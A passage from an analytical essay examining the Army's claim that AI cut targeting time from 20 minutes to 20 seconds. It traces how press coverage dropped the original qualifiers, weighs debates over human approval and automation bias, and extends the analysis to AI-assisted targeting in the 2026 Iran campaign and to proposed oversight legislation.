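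In October 2020 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the satellite-to-weapon experiment was "supposedly" accomplished within 20 seconds, and it kept that word when it updated the paper almost a year later (Congressional Research Service, 2021). Murray had meanwhile put his name to written Senate testimony, *Fiscal Year 2022 Army Modernization Program* (Bush, Murray and Peterson, 2021), which describes Project Convergence without giving a sensor-to-shooter time. The omission may mean little in a survey of the Army's whole modernisation budget, although the testimony does report that the Army had cut the average time for approving a requirements document from 245 days to 119.

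Later exercises have not made the comparison much easier. NTSA's *Army Experiment Brings Military Closer to Joint All-Domain Command, Control Goal* describes the fifth exercise, which tested the Army's newer command software in March and April 2025 at the National Training Center, where Richardson's 14-minute average came from. The article gives no time for a fire mission. The nearest later figure is Captain Ezekannagha's one to two minutes for a counterfire order, which is an officer's judgement rather than a measurement.

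## How the figure spread, and its use in arguments about AI and the speed of war

Press coverage began to drop the qualifiers from the 20-second figure on the day General Murray gave it in public. Breaking Defense quoted his claim of "some success" in less than 20 seconds, but its headline was "Target Gone In 20 Seconds" and its opening line gave the time without the hedge. The headline also had the 20 seconds ending when the target was destroyed rather than when the gun fired.

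About a week later, Breaking Defense reported that AI algorithms had cut the time to 20 seconds "in one recent test". It changed "less than 20" to 20, dropped "some success" and gave AI all the credit, but readers could still see that the result came from a single test and might not be typical. Both articles appeared before the September demonstrations and, like Murray, compared the new time with "tens of minutes" rather than 20 minutes.

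At the demonstrations, officials gave reporters the two numbers together. "Twenty minutes" sounds more like a measurement than "tens of minutes" does, and the matching numbers are easy to remember. Roque qualified the claim with "seemingly achieved", but described the cut as one in the "decision-making cycle". That cycle could end when someone approves a strike, before the order reaches the gun.

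### How the qualifiers disappeared

Kris Osborn, writing for Fox News a week after the demonstrations, restored some of the hedging with the developers' "as much as", "as little as" and "in some cases". Osborn later dropped all three phrases in an article for Warrior Maven, the military technology website that Osborn runs, writing that AI-enabled systems shorten the process "from 20 minutes down to 20 seconds". The article quotes an interview from 2022, so it appeared well over a year after Yuma. Its use of the present tense makes the best runs of an experiment sound like something the Army can do routinely. Osborn also describes forces destroying targets in seconds or even milliseconds, but no shell or missile could cover any real distance in milliseconds.

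C4ISRNET's *National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency boss reveals data strategy* (2021) credits the cut from 20 minutes to 20 seconds "in demonstrations" to Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon-wide plan, rather than to the Army's own exercise. The story covered a conference speech by the head of the agency, which analyses satellite images for the US military and intelligence services. C4ISRNET ran it as conference news and the page has no sponsor's label, although at least one online discussion later treated it as an advertisement by the defence contractor Northrop Grumman.

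That story appeared in October 2021, the same month Murray and Hagner published the Army's looser figure of under 30 seconds. The press kept using the 20-second figure, although Murray, the general who had made it public, had spoken only of "tens of seconds" earlier that year.

An AFCEA article described the rival figure of 32 seconds in two ways, first as the time FIRESTORM takes to relay data back to soldiers and later as "decision-making time", which could include a person's approval.

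The Congressional Research Service was more careful. It qualified the claim with "supposedly" and gave no older time for comparison, so readers could not work out a percentage or ratio from it. But neither it nor any of the other outlets that printed the claim had its own measurement. The evidence for the 20 seconds is still what Army officials said in the autumn of 2020, along with reporters' impressions that the demonstrations moved fast.

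### Are people too slow?

Murray and Hagner use the Yuma result to argue for faster warfare. They write that AI lets commanders decide sooner, which leaves the enemy with fewer options. They warn that China's spending on AI and cloud computing could give it an advantage through faster data processing alone. "Future war will occur at machine speed," they conclude, and armies able to fight at that speed will have a decisive advantage.

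The Yuma result supports one part of this argument, that software can make the steps before the shot much faster. It cannot show that the faster side wins, because nobody at Yuma was shooting back. The argument also leaves open what the person in the sequence should do. Murray and Hagner write that a person always makes the decision under Army policy, but that before debating the person's exact role "we first need to prove that we can develop the loop". But engineers who build the loop first must decide what the operator sees and how many clicks an approval takes, which settles much of the person's role before the debate starts.

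Murray went further in 2021. At an online event on the law of armed conflict, reported by Asia Times, he asked whether a person could pick out the dangerous drones in a swarm of 100 and then make "100 individual engagement decisions". He said that with the swarm three kilometres away, there would not be 30 seconds to stand around a map and discuss it.

The arithmetic supports his argument. A drone would have to fly at 360 kilometres an hour to cover three kilometres in 30 seconds, and many small drones are much slower. But even at 100 kilometres an hour, the swarm would arrive in 108 seconds, which leaves about one second for each drone. An operator who took 20 seconds over each would need more than half an hour. A person could instead give one order to fire on the whole swarm, which keeps a human decision but is safe only if everything in that part of the sky is hostile.

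Murray pointed out that air defences already work this way. The Army's C-RAM guns, which shoot down incoming rockets and shells, fire when their radar detects one, and its Patriot missile batteries can engage automatically until a person turns that setting off. He would still require a person in any decision to use lethal force against another human, but a system can follow that rule only if it can detect when a human is there. Asia Times notes that Patriot batteries in automatic mode mistakenly killed three American and British pilots in 2003.

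He also argued that software might choose targets better than soldiers do. He said tank gunners once qualified by naming 80 percent of the vehicles on a set of flash cards, while algorithms in the Army's experiments reached about 98.8 percent. That rate would still mean about 12 mistakes in every 1,000 identifications. He did not say that the gunners and the algorithms had taken the same test, and General Coffman had called some of the recognition software at Yuma "brittle".

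None of this reasoning depends on the 20-second figure, which came from the different problem of engaging one ground target at a time. The Army reached 20 seconds with a person approving each shot, so the figure is, if anything, evidence against the view that people are too slow. It does not show whether the same person could approve 100 shots in a row or would notice a bad one.

Others have argued for speed without using the figure. Two employees of Scale AI, a company that sells AI to the US government, wrote in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that future leaders will have only seconds to make decisions that commanders once had time to consider. Their evidence is an imagined battle, and their most concrete example is about paperwork. After heavy losses, a commander decides which surviving units to combine, and software then transfers the personnel, medical and supply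 records, so that the new battalion is ready in one hour instead of eight. The two writers use the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, automatic thinking and slow, effortful thinking, and leave the slow kind to the commander. An army could gain a lot of speed this way without hurrying the decision, and much of the time saved at Yuma probably came from speeding up the same kind of work.

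### Did the operators lose control?

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, cited the same 20-second figure as a warning. Soon after the demonstrations, Laura Nolan, a programmer who had resigned from Google over Project Maven, wrote in *AI Enabled Kill Webs and the Slippery Slope towards Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the Army had "boasted" of detecting and firing on a target within that time. She quotes the second Breaking Defense article's description of equipment on the drones word for word, so she probably took the figure from it too. By then, the figure was already being repeated without Murray's qualifier, "some success".

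Nolan asked whether an operator can make a sound decision about a newly detected target in under 20 seconds, or is only pressing an "I-believe button" to approve the software's recommendation. She was also troubled that soldiers could order strikes through a smartphone app, whose small screen shows little of the surroundings. She found nothing in the public reporting about how the Army trained operators to understand the software's weaknesses, or how it guarded against automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion.

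She was right that the operator had very little time in the fastest runs. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds and the software used some of that, so the person had less, and may have needed it for two separate approvals. No official said how much less. The Army's answer, which Major General John George gave to Fox News, was that FIRESTORM does not pull the trigger and that the operator says which weapon fires. From that we know who gave the order, but not what the operator knew about the target or had time to check.

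However, much of the 20 minutes under the old procedure went on relaying and retyping, and the officer who approved the mission may have spent only a few seconds on it. Snyder and colleagues found that the slower check was not always careful. Software that removes the retyping could leave the approver as much time as before, or more time for a second look. No official described a system that would fire by itself if the operator waited.

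The figure does not show that the operators lost control. Nolan accepted that Yuma had "a human decision maker in the loop" and that the system was not quite what most people mean by an autonomous weapon. She called it a step on a slippery slope, but supporting that claim requires some reason to expect the next step.

If an approval takes ten seconds, it accounts for less than one percent of a 20-minute mission but half of a 20-second one. Once software has shortened the other steps, the approval becomes the largest remaining delay, and an army that judges its system by total time will feel pressure to hurry or remove the person who gives it. Nolan made a related point when she wrote that a system built to reduce this time may not reward an operator for being vigilant. The Army may never give in to this pressure, since both its policy and Murray's own rule about lethal force stand against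 it, but setting a target time with no minimum for the approval increases the pressure.

Another of her criticisms is weaker. She contrasted the Pentagon's principle that AI should be reliable with an interface at Yuma that let crews fit new equipment to a drone without "time-consuming safety recertifications". In the Breaking Defense article, that phrase refers to attaching new equipment pods to the aircraft, which has little bearing on whether the targeting software was reliable.

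Fairly simple trials could settle the dispute. The Army could record how long operators take to approve a strike under the old and new procedures, then slip some wrong targets into the recommendations and count how many the operators refuse. If the Army has run such trials, it has not published the results.

### Iran and the debate in 2026

The same argument returned in 2026 with far larger numbers, during Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that the Pentagon's software had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets and compress targeting "from days into seconds". The software was mainly the Maven Smart System, which Stanley traces to the start of Project Maven in 2017. The statement does not mention Project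 Convergence or suggest that the campaign grew out of the Army's 2020 claim.

Stanley's claim of a cut from days to seconds has the same weakness, because Stanley gives neither a start nor an end point for the process being timed. A page later, Stanley writes that the time to "synchronize" targeting in the region fell "from weeks to hours", again without defining either point. Read literally, the first cut is at least 2,880-fold (two days to one minute), while the second could be as little as 14-fold (two weeks to one day). The two phrases presumably describe different processes.

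The most quoted number comes from a lawsuit about air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued the AI company xAI over gas turbines that power its data centres, and the government asked the court to dismiss the case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) quotes a sworn declaration in which Stanley credits xAI's Grok model, working through Maven, with helping US forces send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. Stanley was explaining why the military needed Grok's power supply to stay on, and so had reason to rate the model's contribution highly. The motion gives no estimate of how many targets the same forces would have hit without Grok.

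Striking 2,000 targets in 96 hours averages one every 173 seconds. The Iran figure is a rate for a whole force working on many targets at once, so it doesn't show how long each target took and isn't comparable to the Army's 20 seconds. Staffs could reach that rate by spending two full days on every target with 1,000 in progress at any moment, or by spending 20 seconds on each and sitting idle most of the time.

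The U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* quotes General Caine as saying that the force struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, one every 86 seconds. Staffs had picked hundreds of the targets in the opening attack before the campaign began. Sensor-to-shooter time matters most for a target that appears without warning and may soon move.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' event transcript *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, the panellist Steven Feldstein used the word "scale" to describe what was new about the war, particularly in targeting with Maven. Scale describes the 2,000 targets better than speed does. The moderator noted that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, had confirmed the command's use of AI and had said that humans make the final decisions to strike.

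How carefully those decisions could be made depends partly on how many people shared them. One officer approving all 2,000 targets without sleep would have had 173 seconds for each. With ten officers on duty at all times, each could have spent almost 29 minutes on a target. Neither Stanley's statement nor the brief gives the number of approvers, so the strike rate cannot show whether they were careful.

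Critics increasingly question the value of human approval. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that it may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that automation bias and shrinking decision windows turn supervision into "rubber-stamping". That argument concerns a human *on* the loop, who watches the system and can stop it. At Yuma nothing fired until a person approved it, which is a stronger safeguard, although automation bias can affect both arrangements.

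Campaigners' demands have also widened. In 2020 Nolan described software that recommends targets as a step towards the weapons her campaign opposed. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) joins the same campaign in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as "the basis for targeting decisions" until states agree on rules. That could cover a program like FIRESTORM even if a person approved every shot, depending on how much other information that person had.

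Three House members from both parties have proposed something narrower. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), their bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon. Because of the "or", oversight without approval might be enough. The bill would also make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. That check would probably be the stronger safeguard, since it would give the approver something to compare with the software's recommendation, but it would also take time. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, want legislators to ask Pentagon officials what protections against civilian harm they have when they use AI for targeting. A useful answer would include how many minutes those protections add to a strike,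 and whether commanders may skip them when a target is about to move.
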